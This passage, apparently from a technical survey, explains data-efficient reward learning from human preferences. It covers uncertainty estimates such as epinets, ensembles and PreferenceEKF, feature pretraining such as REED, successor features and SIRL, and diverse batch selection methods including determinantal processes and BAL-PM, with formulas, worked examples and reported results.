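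Osband, Wen and colleagues therefore test joint predictions, which cover several answers at once. They give the example of a drawing that people might call a rabbit or a duck. If the drawing is truly ambiguous, knowing one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's, but if the network has merely seen too little data, the first answer should be enough to predict the second.

The earlier pairs A and B show how this works for preferences. Every ensemble member predicted 0.5 for A, while two predicted 0.05 and two predicted 0.95 for B. If two labellers answer independently, the ensemble therefore predicts a 50% chance that they agree on A and a 90.5% chance that they agree on B. Collecting two answers to many such pairs would show whether the ensemble's disagreement is justified.

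Osband, Wen and colleagues proved that a model can predict single labels well and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, but that good joint predictions, which cover several labels at once, are enough for near-optimal decisions. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an epinet barely changed the quality of single-label predictions. Its joint predictions were better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, even though it had fewer parameters than two of those networks.

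*RewardUQ* also measures how often a model is confident but wrong. Those errors matter most for active querying, because a learner that selects comparisons by their uncertainty will not send a human the comparisons it gets wrong this way.

### PreferenceEKF

An ensemble usually has to be retrained on all its data after new answers arrive. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this with a Kalman filter, a method for tracking things like the position of a moving vehicle from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate and a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the estimate is, and updates both after each measurement. In the paper's method, PreferenceEKF, the filter tracks the parameters of a reward model, and the measurements are the labeller's answers.

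The obstacle is the size of the covariance matrix, which grows with the square of the number of parameters. The reward models in the main tests had two hidden layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone have 4,096 weights, whose covariance matrix would have nearly 17 million entries. PreferenceEKF tracks only 200 numbers, so its matrix has 40,000 entries.

1. Train the network briefly on eight answered queries and save its weights at 200 points along the way.
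2. Find the 200 main directions in which the weights varied. These directions define a subspace, a small slice of all the possible settings of the network.
3. Start with a bell-shaped distribution over positions in this subspace.
4. Draw 100 positions, convert each to a full reward model, and use their predictions to find the query with the highest mutual information.
5. Update the distribution with the answer, then return to step 4.

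The "E" in the name stands for "extended", which means that the filter replaces the curved Bradley-Terry formula with a straight-line approximation around its current estimate. With a single parameter, the update is

K = v × h / (v × h² + n)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (answer − predicted probability)

new variance = v − K × h × v

Here v is the current variance of the parameter, h is how fast the predicted probability changes with the parameter, and n is the assumed noise in the answers. Zhou and Biyik set both n and the starting variance to 0.07. Suppose raising the parameter by 1 widens the score gap by 2. If the predicted probability is 0.5, then h is 0.5 and K is 0.4, so an answer of 1 moves the estimate by 0.2 and cuts the variance by 20%. If the predicted probability is 0.9 instead, the same answer moves the estimate by only 0.017 and cuts the variance by 3%.

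Assuming constant noise is a questionable simplification. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer has a variance of 0.25 when the two options are tied. With that value for n, the first answer would cut the variance by only 7%. The filter may therefore become too confident after answers to near-ties.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour that includes simulated walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each method received answers to 68 pairs from a pool of 150,000, including the first eight. The answers came from a simulated labeller that got roughly 5 to 15% of the pairs wrong. The table gives differences in the average height of the learning curve, which shows how well the reward model predicted answers to 3,000 test pairs. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network, and the last-layer method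 draws random samples of the final layer's weights.

| Method | Gain from active over random querying | p-value of the gain | Lead of active PreferenceEKF over the active method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

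Active querying helped the ensemble most and made no significant difference to PreferenceEKF. On these averages, PreferenceEKF with random queries would still be about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with actively chosen queries, so most of its advantage in label efficiency seems to come from how it learns from each answer. PreferenceEKF's lead over last-layer sampling was not significant.

However, PreferenceEKF was much faster. An active run took 12 minutes on average, about a fifth of the ensemble's time, while last-layer sampling took 13 hours. This was partly because PreferenceEKF trained only on the newest answer, while the others retrained on all the answers. But when Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to match, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn.

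PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error of the five methods, but the active ensemble had a better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual answer. This comparison covered three runs on one walking task.

A larger ensemble can close much of the gap in accuracy. In a separate experiment with five sampled models each, PreferenceEKF gave the correct answer a typical probability of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the ensemble and 0.46 for dropout. Dropout therefore did worse than always predicting 0.5. With 100 models each, PreferenceEKF reached 0.77 and the ensemble 0.73.

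V-D4RL is a version of the benchmark in which the reward model receives images. For these tests, Zhou and Biyik used a pretrained image network, 150 initial answers instead of eight, and a 500-dimensional subspace. Across three tasks, PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble and better than dropout. The benefit of active querying varied by task.

With real answers from crowdworkers, active querying did not beat random querying for any of the five methods, and none of them predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this was because the crowdworkers had different preferences, while their filter assumes a single labeller. With simulated answers, policies trained on each method's reward model performed about equally well. PreferenceEKF is sensitive to its noise settings, and it is unclear whether it would work for reward models the size of a large language model.

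### When every member starts from the same pretrained network

Reward models in robot control usually start from random weights. For language models, each ensemble member usually starts from a network pretrained on a large amount of text. Pretraining greatly reduces the number of human answers needed, but it also gives all the members the same starting point.

Suppose the pretrained network's features capture how fluent a summary is but not whether its facts are right. Every ensemble member can fit the early human answers by rewarding fluency, and will then confidently prefer a fluent summary with a wrong date. Because the members disagree so little, the learner doesn't ask a human to make the comparison that would correct them.

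Gleave and Irving reported the first clear sign of this problem in 2022. For each ensemble member, they copied a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, replaced its last layer with random weights, and trained the entire copy on people's comparisons of summaries. At each step, the learner drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858 and revealed the answer to one of them, until it had 4,096 answers. They tried choosing the comparison with the highest ensemble variance, the one with a predicted preference probability closest to 0.5, and Thompson sampling, which picks a random member and follows its scores. Over five runs, none of these rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random querying.

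To find out why, they tested whether the ensemble's variance matched its errors. This requires the true probability of each answer, which human data don't provide, so they trained a reward model on all the human answers and used it as a simulated labeller with known probabilities. They then ranked the pairs by the ensemble's variance and by its error. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. The variance therefore explained at most about 13% of the differences in error. Yet the ensemble's average predictions of human choices were well calibrated.

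Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model, but they did not test this by training several models from scratch. The task may also have left little room for improvement. Even with all 92,858 comparisons, a model of this size agreed with the labellers on only 62% of test pairs, while random guessing would give 50%.

Later that year, Irving co-authored a more positive result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) added an epinet to BERT, a pretrained language model, and used it to choose training examples for text classification. With half as many labels, the model matched the accuracy of ordinary training. Carefully tuned ensembles and dropout also helped, but the epinet needed less computation. A shared pretrained network therefore doesn't rule out useful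 uncertainty estimates. However, these tasks used labels for single examples, which are often less ambiguous than a preference between two summaries.

Random priors make the heads differ, but they can't restore information that the backbone has lost. If two summaries have identical features, each head gives them the same score, so every head predicts a preference probability of 0.5 and the variance across heads is zero. The ImageNet epinet partly avoided this problem by giving some of its fixed random networks the image directly, so they could distinguish images that the main network's features did not. *RewardUQ* found that the size and starting point of the pretrained model had the largest effects on performance. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, and the comparison suggests that much of it would have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling.

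### Why the estimates are weakest when labels are fewest

Active querying could save the most labels early on, but uncertainty estimates are least reliable then. After eight answers, the members of an ensemble differ mainly because of their random starting weights and priors, so their disagreement reflects the designer's choices much more than the labeller's preferences. *Epistemic Neural Networks* found that ensembles needed priors to perform well on small datasets. In Gleave and Irving's tests, calibration improved as the reward models got more training data.

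A small budget also makes it hard to check the uncertainty estimates. If a project sets aside 100 answers and sorts the predictions into ten bins of ten, the share of correct predictions in each bin will typically differ from its true value by about 0.1 by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore appear to have a calibration error of about 0.1. Zhou and Biyik had 3,000 test pairs, 44 times the number of answers each method learned from, because a program supplied the labels. A project that pays people for every answer would rarely buy that many for testing, so it would have to choose its method and settings largely from results on other tasks.

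## What can a learner find out about behaviour before anyone labels it?

An agent produces far more behaviour than people can label. In one of the robot tasks described below, the agent acts for a million steps during training, and 50 comparisons of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 of them. A network can still learn features from the unlabelled steps, because they record which states occur, what each action does and where each kind of behaviour leads. A reward model that starts from good features needs fewer human answers, even if the learner picks its queries at random.

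### Features that reconstruct behaviour

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a state or segment into a short vector, and the decoder rebuilds the original from that vector as well as it can. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each feature a mean m and a spread s, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. For an input x, a common training objective is

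loss = average of ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + ½ Σ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sum over the features and keeps each one close to a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. A feature with m = 0 and s = 1 for every input carries no information and adds nothing to the second term. When m = 1 and s = 0.5, a feature adds about 0.82. An informative feature therefore has to reduce the reconstruction error by more than it increases the second term. Inputs with similar raw numbers usually get similar vectors.

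### Features that predict the next state

A network learns a self-predictive representation by predicting the features of the next state from the current state and action, so it doesn't have to reconstruct every detail of a state. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) applied this idea to reward models in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and called the method REED. They expected actions with similar outcomes to get similar features, so that an answer about one would also apply to the other.

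In REED, one network encodes the current state and action together, and a linear layer uses the result to predict the encoding of the next state. If p is the prediction and v is the actual encoding, the simpler of two training objectives is

loss = −cos(p, v)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The weakness of this objective is that an encoder could give every state the same vector, which would make every prediction perfect and the features useless. Researchers call this collapse. The other objective, a contrastive one, guards against it by making the network pick out the true next state from a set of candidates:

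loss = −ln [exp(cos(p, v)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(p, v(k))/τ)]

The sum runs over the candidates v(k), and τ controls how strongly small differences affect the loss. If there were 100 candidates and all the vectors were identical, the network could do no better than chance, and the loss would be ln 100, or about 4.6.

Some recent systems predict the change in the state directly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, trained an encoder this way on the pooled behaviour from many users' datasets. They then froze the encoder and fitted a small reward network for each group of users with similar tastes, so the few noisy labels from each user did not affect the features.

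### Features that show where behaviour leads

One-step prediction covers only the immediate future. A successor measure covers the long run by counting how often a policy will visit each state, with less weight on later visits. *P-BFM* (2026), which uses the idea to control humanoid robots, defines it in a form equivalent to

M(x | s, a) = Σ γ^k × P(the robot is in state x after k + 1 steps)

where s and a are the current state and action, k runs from 0 upwards, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

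Suppose γ is 0.5 and a robot's policy takes it to the hall on the next step and then to the kitchen, where it stays. The measure is 1 for the hall and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1 for the kitchen. If the kitchen gives a reward of 1 per step and the hall gives none, the discounted total is 1. If the hall gives 3 per step and the kitchen −1, the total is 2. The same two values of the measure give the total for any reward, so a network can learn them before anyone expresses a preference.

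A table covering every pair of states would be far too large for a real robot. The forward-backward method replaces it with a product of two learned vectors:

M(x | s, a) ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(x)] × ρ(x)

Here ρ(x) is how common state x is in the data, and z is a list of numbers that selects one policy from a large family. The vector B(x) describes x as a destination. Two states have similar B vectors if the same behaviours lead to both, after allowing for how common each state is.

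Training uses the fact that predictions from successive steps must be consistent. The visits expected from now on are the next state plus γ times the visits expected after that. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use the standard objective

loss = E[(F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γ F(s′, a′, z) · B(x))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z) · B(s′)]

where x is a random recorded state, s′ is the state that followed s, and a′ is the policy's next action. The first term keeps successive predictions consistent, and the second raises the prediction for states that the robot actually reached. An extra penalty stops the components of B from duplicating one another.

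This training can be unstable because the features and policies depend on each other. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, removed this circular dependence by learning the features for one fixed policy. This improved performance on new rewards by an average of 24%, without further training.

### Why better features need fewer answers

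Suppose a reward model must identify the right one of 1,024 possible reward functions. Each answer carries at most one bit, so this takes at least ten answers. If the features rule out all but 32, and the right one is among them, the minimum falls to five. Random queries usually provide less than one bit each, so both numbers would be higher in practice, but the smaller set would still require fewer answers.

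For successor features, Yang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the components of B. The reward model then only has to learn one weight per feature, which meant 50 or 100 weights in their experiments. They derive a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and the errors from pretraining, the bound grows with

√(number of features / number of answers)

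With 100 features and 2,000 answers, this is about 0.22, and 50 features with 1,000 answers give the same value. All else being equal, halving the number of features halves the number of answers needed for the same guarantee. The bound gets worse if the compared segments rarely differ in some feature, because the answers then give little information about its weight. Choosing queries that spread over the features could help, but this would be a separate gain from reducing the number of features.

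To measure the benefit of features alone, an experiment should compare learners with and without them, using random queries for both. To measure the benefit of active querying, it should compare random queries with chosen ones, using the same features for both. Many published comparisons change the features and the query method at once, or change the policy's training as well.

### REED and the tenfold saving

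Metcalf and colleagues added REED to two existing algorithms. Most of their gains came with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that recalculates the rewards of stored behaviour whenever the reward model changes. The combined method alternates between learning features and learning preferences:

1. Train the encoder to predict the next state's features, using all the behaviour stored so far.
2. Copy the encoder into the reward model, which adds a layer that turns the features into a reward.
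3. Find the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of three reward models disagrees most, and ask the labeller to compare them.
4. Train the reward models on the answers.
5. Update the rewards of the stored behaviour, train the policy for 20,000 or 30,000 steps, and return to step 1.

These intervals are for simulated walking and running robots. When limited to 50 answers, the learner asked for five at a time. The labeller was also simulated, and in the main tests it always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

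The following year, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues added tests using camera images in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. They reported that REED improved sample efficiency "by an order of magnitude", meaning that 50 labels with REED gave the same performance as 500 without it on three tasks. The table shows their scores for PEBBLE when the reward model received the robot's state. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. The scores are averaged over all of training, so they reflect both how fast the agent learned and its final performance.

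| Task | No REED, 50 labels | No REED, 200 labels | No REED, 500 labels | REED (cosine), 50 labels | REED (contrastive), 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The tenfold saving in labels holds for the four-legged robot. For the two-legged robot, 50 labels with REED did better than 200 without it but worse than 500, so the saving was between fourfold and tenfold. For the cheetah it was about fourfold. Results varied a good deal across the ten runs. From camera images, 50 labels with contrastive REED beat 500 without it on all three tasks, but the cheetah scores were only 0.05 and 0.02, so neither agent had learned to run well.

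REED helped less with PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 algorithm. With 50 labels, contrastive REED raised the score from 0.51 to 0.58 on the two-legged robot, but it lowered the cheetah's score from 0.50 to 0.47.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether any extra training task would have helped as much. They replaced next-state prediction with matching each camera image to an altered copy of itself. For the two-legged robot with 50 labels, image matching left the score at 0.06, while the two versions of REED reached 0.18 and 0.28. The difference was less clear elsewhere. The cheetah's score, averaged over all label budgets, was 0.09 with image matching and 0.10 or 0.14 with REED.

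On robot-arm tasks, REED may have helped because it changes the network to encode states and actions separately, rather than because it trains the network to predict the next state. With 2,500 labels, contrastive REED raised the score for pressing a button from 0.37 to 0.49, but separate encoding without any predictive training raised it to 0.58. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, separate encoding alone scored 0.33 and contrastive REED scored 0.21. The cosine version of REED collapsed when the reward model received the robot's state, probably because successive states were so similar.

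All these experiments used disagreement to choose queries. REED may also have improved the choice of queries, because the encoder trains before each selection. Without a version that used random queries, we can't tell how much of the saving came from the features alone.

### Pretraining on behaviour without rewards

Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested successor features with random queries. For each of four simulated environments, they trained one forward-backward model on 5,000 recorded episodes from an agent that had explored without a reward. They reused that model for four tasks in the same environment. A simulated labeller then compared 2,000 random pairs of 200-step segments for each task.

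The method averages the B vectors over each segment to get a vector b, then scores the segment as z · b, without a separate reward network. It finds z by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss, so that z points towards the preferred segments and away from the others. The same z also selects a policy from the family learned in pretraining. The frozen version of the method updates only z, while the fine-tuned version also updates the features and the policy.

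Yang and colleagues compared the method with several others. Two of these, the ensemble method of Shin and colleagues and CLARIFY (2025), choose their own queries. Yang and colleagues also combined the pretrained model with a separate reward network trained on preferences in the usual way. Each number in the table is an average over four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Environment | Shin and colleagues, active | CLARIFY, active | Frozen features, random | Separate reward network, random | Fine-tuned features, random |
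|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 276 | 272 | 424 | 537 | 622 |
| Two-legged robot | 254 | 249 | 533 | 601 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 603 | 663 | 714 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 338 | 318 | 69 | not tested | 571 |

With fine-tuning, the pretrained model did better with random queries than the two active methods did without pretraining in all four environments. Pretraining also supplied policies, so this result doesn't show that the features made each label more useful. The active methods had to learn a policy from poor recordings of random-looking exploration. For the two-legged robot, the pretrained model scored 601 even with a separate reward network, so much of its lead over the active methods probably came from starting with better policies. Learning preferences directly in the feature space accounts for at most the rise from 601 to 763.

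Yang and colleagues also tested the method with fewer labels, in a second set-up that built the pairs from 400 short segments. When they cut the comparisons from 2,000 to 200, the four-legged robot's performance fell by only about 10% and remained better than with Shin and colleagues' method.

The results with human labels are harder to interpret. With 200 comparisons of a robot arm pressing a button, the pretrained method succeeded 71% of the time, against 70% for the best alternative. On two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, with 100 human comparisons each, it scored 89 against 75 for the best alternative on one, and 70 against 76 on the other. However, 55% and 60% of the human answers in these datasets contradicted the reward used for scoring. The score of 89 therefore probably reflects the recorded behaviour the robot learned from rather than what the labels taught it.

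### When features leave out what people care about

A feature can be useful for prediction and irrelevant to preferences, or the reverse. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee. A VAE has to reconstruct the position of every joint, but the person may mostly care whether the cup is upright. If the cup's tilt affects only 3 of 2,000 input numbers, the encoder can discard it with little increase in reconstruction error. The reward model would then be unable to distinguish a level cup from a tilted one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when an encoder learns only from unlabelled behaviour, nothing specifies which features it should keep.

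Successor features have a related limit. Zheng and colleagues proved that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of states and actions. With fewer dimensions, errors in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. The proof doesn't show that the rewards people want are among them, so the practical question is how well the features express the rewards people want.

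Yang and colleagues tested this by fitting the true rewards of their 16 tasks as weighted sums of the frozen features. The mean squared error ranged from 0.0004 to 0.058, which they took as strong support for the method. But the largest value means a typical error of 0.24 per step, which is considerable for rewards between 0 and 1. The smallest is misleading because it came from a maze task in which the robot had to reach the bottom-right room, which it rarely visited in the recordings. The reward in the data was therefore almost always zero, and predicting zero everywhere would also have given a small error. The fine-tuned agent scored only 6 out of 1,000 on this task.

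Features from a model trained on a much broader dataset might include more of what people notice. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses pretrained video models to infer labels for unlabelled pairs from a handful of human answers. It warns that biases in the video models may carry over to the reward and the robot's behaviour.

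### Asking people which behaviours are similar

Another remedy is to ask people directly what matters to them. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most similar. Two movements may look different but share important features, such as keeping a cup upright and away from a laptop. The encoder learns from the answers to place such movements close together.

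Let d(A, P) be the squared distance between the feature vectors of the two similar movements, and d(A, N) the squared distance from one of them to the odd one out. The training objective is

loss = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where α is a margin. If α is 1, d(A, P) is 1 and d(A, N) is 3, the loss is zero. If d(A, N) is only 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and training moves the odd one out further away. The full objective applies this formula twice, so that each of the similar movements serves once as A.

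Bobu and colleagues compared these features with those of a VAE, with features learned from other preference queries, and with the output of a network with random, untrained weights. They drew all similarity and preference queries at random, so differences between the methods came from the features and not from the choice of queries. They tested the methods on a small grid and on a robot arm. Each arm movement had 2,037 input numbers, but only four features affected the simulated person's preferences.

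With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL predicted new preferences better than every other method in both tests. The VAE did about as well as the other alternatives on the grid but much worse than them on the arm, where even untrained features did better. Starting SIRL from the VAE's weights improved its results on the grid but worsened them on the arm. Learning to reconstruct behaviour can therefore be worse than no pretraining if it makes the features people care about harder to recover.

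In a smaller experiment with people, ten participants each answered 100 similarity queries and 100 preference queries about the robot arm. The researchers pooled the similarity answers to train one set of features, then fitted a separate reward model to each person's preferences. SIRL's features predicted the two relevant distances, to the table and the laptop, about twice as well as random features did. SIRL also predicted preferences significantly better, including those of people whose similarity answers it had not used.

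However, the improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and this experiment did not include a VAE. Participants also knew in advance which two features mattered, so their answers could more easily reflect them. Some still found it hard to weigh one feature against the other when judging similarity.

The main drawback of similarity queries is the number of extra questions. On the simulated arm, 100 similarity answers were not enough to beat the alternatives, and the best results used 1,000. That is twice the largest label budget in the REED table, and the learner still has to ask about preferences afterwards. Similarity queries make more sense when many people or tasks can share the features. If the features save each person 50 preference answers, for example, the time spent on 1,000 similarity answers is recovered after 20 people, provided both kinds of question take equally long. A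 similarity query may well take longer, since the person has to watch three movements instead of two.

For a single person with one fixed preference, the same budget could go to more preference queries instead of similarity queries. Bobu and colleagues gave the preference-based methods an equal amount of human data for pretraining, but those answers reflected other simulated people's preferences. They did not test whether 1,000 similarity answers are more useful than 1,000 extra answers about the preference the robot was supposed to learn.

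## How does a representation stop queries from repeating each other?

Features can also keep a learner from asking nearly the same question twice. Most systems collect answers in batches, because retraining the reward model after every answer takes time and prevents several people from answering in parallel. The learner therefore has to choose every query in a batch before it sees any of the answers, and the queries with the highest scores are often near-copies of each other.

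### Why the highest scores make a poor batch

Pair B, from the earlier table of scores, has predictions of 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 and a mutual information of 0.71 bit. If the pool also holds a near-copy of B with the same four predictions, the two scores add up to 1.43 bits. However, the first answer would show which half of the ensemble is probably right, and the second would mostly confirm it.

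The joint mutual information of a batch allows for this overlap:

joint information = H(y1, ..., yn) − E[H(y1, ..., yn | θ)]

Here y1 to yn are the answers to the n queries, θ is the set of reward model parameters, and E averages over the ensemble. For B and its copy, the ensemble predicts a 90.5% chance that the two answers agree, so their joint entropy is 1.45 bits instead of 2. Subtracting 0.57 bit of noise leaves 0.88 bit, so the copy adds only 0.17 bit.

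Suppose a pair D has predictions of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. D's own score is much lower, but it splits the ensemble's members into different groups than B does, so none of its information overlaps with B's.

| Second query | Its own score | Joint information with B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of B | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.99 |

*BatchBALD* scores batches by their joint information. It starts with the highest-scoring query, then repeatedly adds the query that raises the joint information most. If the calculation is exact, this greedy method gets at least 63% of the information in the best possible batch.

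The calculation soon becomes too large to do exactly, because the number of possible combinations of answers doubles with each query, from 1,024 for a batch of ten to about 2 × 10^96 for a batch of 320. Sampling can replace the full sum, but Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, considered even greedy approximations impractical for language models.

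A small ensemble also limits what the joint score can measure. Identifying the right member out of four takes 2 bits, so no batch can score higher than that, whatever its size. Once a few queries have nearly reached this limit, every other candidate looks redundant. Distances between feature vectors take less compute and don't have this limit.

### Spreading a batch over the feature space

The learner needs one vector for each query, which is a pair of segments, to measure the distance between two queries. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) gets this vector by subtracting the features of one segment from those of the other. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, two queries with the same difference vector get the same prediction from every possible reward function.

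Consider six candidate queries with two features each, from which the learner has to pick three:

| Query | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | (1, 1) | 0.70 |
| Q2 | (2, 1) | 0.69 |
| Q3 | (1, 2) | 0.68 |
| Q4 | (7, 1) | 0.50 |
| Q5 | (6, 1) | 0.45 |
| Q6 | (4, 5) | 0.30 |

The three highest scores belong to Q1, Q2 and Q3, which sit close together. Greedy k-centre selection spreads the batch out by always adding the candidate farthest from those already chosen:

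1. Start with Q1, which has the highest score.
2. Add Q4, which is the farthest from Q1, at a distance of 6.
3. Measure how far each remaining candidate is from its nearest chosen query. The distance is 1 for Q2, Q3 and Q5, and 5 for Q6, so add Q6.

Every candidate is now within 1 of a chosen query. If we had chosen the three highest-scoring queries instead, Q4 would be 5 away from the nearest one. K-centre selection aims to minimise the largest distance between any candidate and its nearest chosen query, and the greedy version always achieves at most twice the minimum. But the greedy version ignores the scores after the first pick. It also favours isolated points, so a clip of a simulator glitch would be among its first choices.

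Clustering is less sensitive to a single odd point. *The Effectiveness of Variational Autoencoders for Active Learning* (2019), which deals with single examples instead of pairs, divides an autoencoder's feature space into clusters and samples the same number of examples from each. Bıyık and colleagues first cut the pool to the 200 queries with the highest mutual information, then group these into ten clusters. They take the medoid of each cluster, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the others. They don't use the mean, which would be simpler to compute, because there might be no pair of robot movements that produces it.

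Another of their methods, successive elimination, finds the two closest queries on the shortlist and removes the one with the lower score, repeating this until the batch is the right size. In the example, it removes Q2 and Q3 because they score lower than Q1, and Q5 because it scores lower than Q4, again leaving Q1, Q4 and Q6.

Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours dissimilar members. For a batch of two queries with scores q1 and q2 and a distance d between them, the probability is proportional to

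q1² × q2² × (1 − s²), where s = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The similarity s is 1 for identical queries, so a batch of two copies has a probability of zero. The designer sets σ, the distance over which queries count as similar. With σ = 2, the formula gives 0.052 for Q1 and Q2 and 0.122 for Q1 and Q4, so the second batch is more than twice as likely despite its lower scores. For larger batches, the formula becomes the determinant of a matrix of scores and similarities.

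Finding the most probable batch exactly is computationally hard, so Bıyık and colleagues add one query at a time. In the example, the first two picks are Q1 and then Q4. With σ = 2, the third pick is Q2, because its high score outweighs its similarity to Q1. With σ = 3, the third pick is Q6. The balance between score and diversity therefore depends on the designer's choice of σ, which sets how close queries must be to count as similar.

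Bıyık and colleagues tested these methods on five simulated tasks, including driving a car and landing a spacecraft. For each task, they simulated 100 people with different random preferences, who answered six or nine batches of ten queries. The determinantal method learned the preferences best on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on the spacecraft task. Choosing the ten highest-scoring queries ranked last overall. When limited to the computing time of the slowest other batch method, a direct search for the batch with the most joint information did worse than the determinantal method on every task.

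Choosing in batches took about 3 seconds of computation per query, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for a method that designed one query at a time. Part of this difference arose because the batch method picked queries from a fixed pool instead of designing each movement.

These conditions favoured using distance. The simulated people made no mistakes, and their preferences were weighted sums of three to six features that the researchers had chosen, so any difference between two feature vectors could matter to the person. In a learned representation, some differences may have nothing to do with the person's preferences.

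### VARIQuery

Of the more than twenty early selection rules for RLHF that Kaufmann and colleagues list in their survey, only three consider diversity. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *VARIQuery*, applied it to robot tasks without hand-written features. They trained a variational autoencoder on sequences of states and used its features to form diverse queries, while also taking the reward model's estimates into account. Holk's doctoral thesis, *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the diversity step as picking from different clusters in the autoencoder's feature space.

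Suppose 90% of a robot's stored clips show it lying on the floor. About 81% of random pairs would then compare two floor clips. If the floor clips formed a single cluster, a learner that drew the two clips in each pair from different clusters would never compare two of them. It would still need the reward model to avoid pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because the clusters reflect only what the robot does. For example, slow and fast walking might form separate clusters even though the reward model already ranks them correctly.

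Training the autoencoder requires no preference labels, so this kind of diversity is available from the first batch. However, the clusters may separate clips by differences that don't matter to the person's preferences. If the features are as poor a guide to preferences as they were for Bobu and colleagues' robot arm, the clusters could group clips by the arm's position and mix level cups with tilted ones.

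Tests outside RLHF suggest that the choice of representation can determine whether selection helps. *Active Learning of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (2021) compared three ways of turning recorded drives into vectors. With two of them, choosing uncertain examples improved a classifier much faster than choosing at random. With the third, a variational autoencoder, the classifier did worse overall, and the chosen examples seemed no more informative than random ones. In *Incorporating Task-Agnostic Information in Task-Based Active Learning Using a Variational Autoencoder*, adding an autoencoder's features to standard selection rules for a classifier brought no significant improvement.

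### BAL-PM

Melo and colleagues developed BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), a method for language models. They started from Gleave and Irving's negative result with summaries, which they blamed partly on poor uncertainty estimates and partly on redundant batches.

Queries can repeat each other because the pool contains 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, but only about 14,000 different posts. If the reward model is uncertain about a post's summaries, all the comparisons of them may score highly. When Melo and colleagues selected batches by mutual information alone, only about 70% of the posts in each batch were distinct, and the first batch included some posts more than ten times.

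BAL-PM adds a term that rewards the learner for choosing prompts, in this case Reddit posts, from thinly covered parts of the language model's feature space:

score = mutual information + β × [ln D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d]

D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so prompts in sparse regions score higher. n(x) is the number of already chosen prompts within that neighbour's distance of x. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and β and d are settings. The bracketed term comes from an estimate of the entropy of the chosen prompts, which is higher when they are more spread out.

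Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01 and d to 1. The first prompt chosen in a neighbourhood then lowers its neighbours' scores by 0.01, the second by another 0.005 and the third by another 0.0033. These reductions are small, but the mutual information is also just a few hundredths when an ensemble's members disagree only mildly.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the language model once over the whole pool and store its feature vectors for the prompts and responses.
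2. Train an ensemble of small networks on the stored vectors and the answers collected so far.
3. Compute the mutual information for each candidate comparison.
4. Pick the comparison with the highest total score, update the neighbour counts, and repeat until the batch holds 320 comparisons.
5. Collect the answers and return to step 2.

Each pick takes little compute because only the neighbour counts change within a batch. The large language model never needs retraining, so the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, even with a base model of 140 billion parameters.

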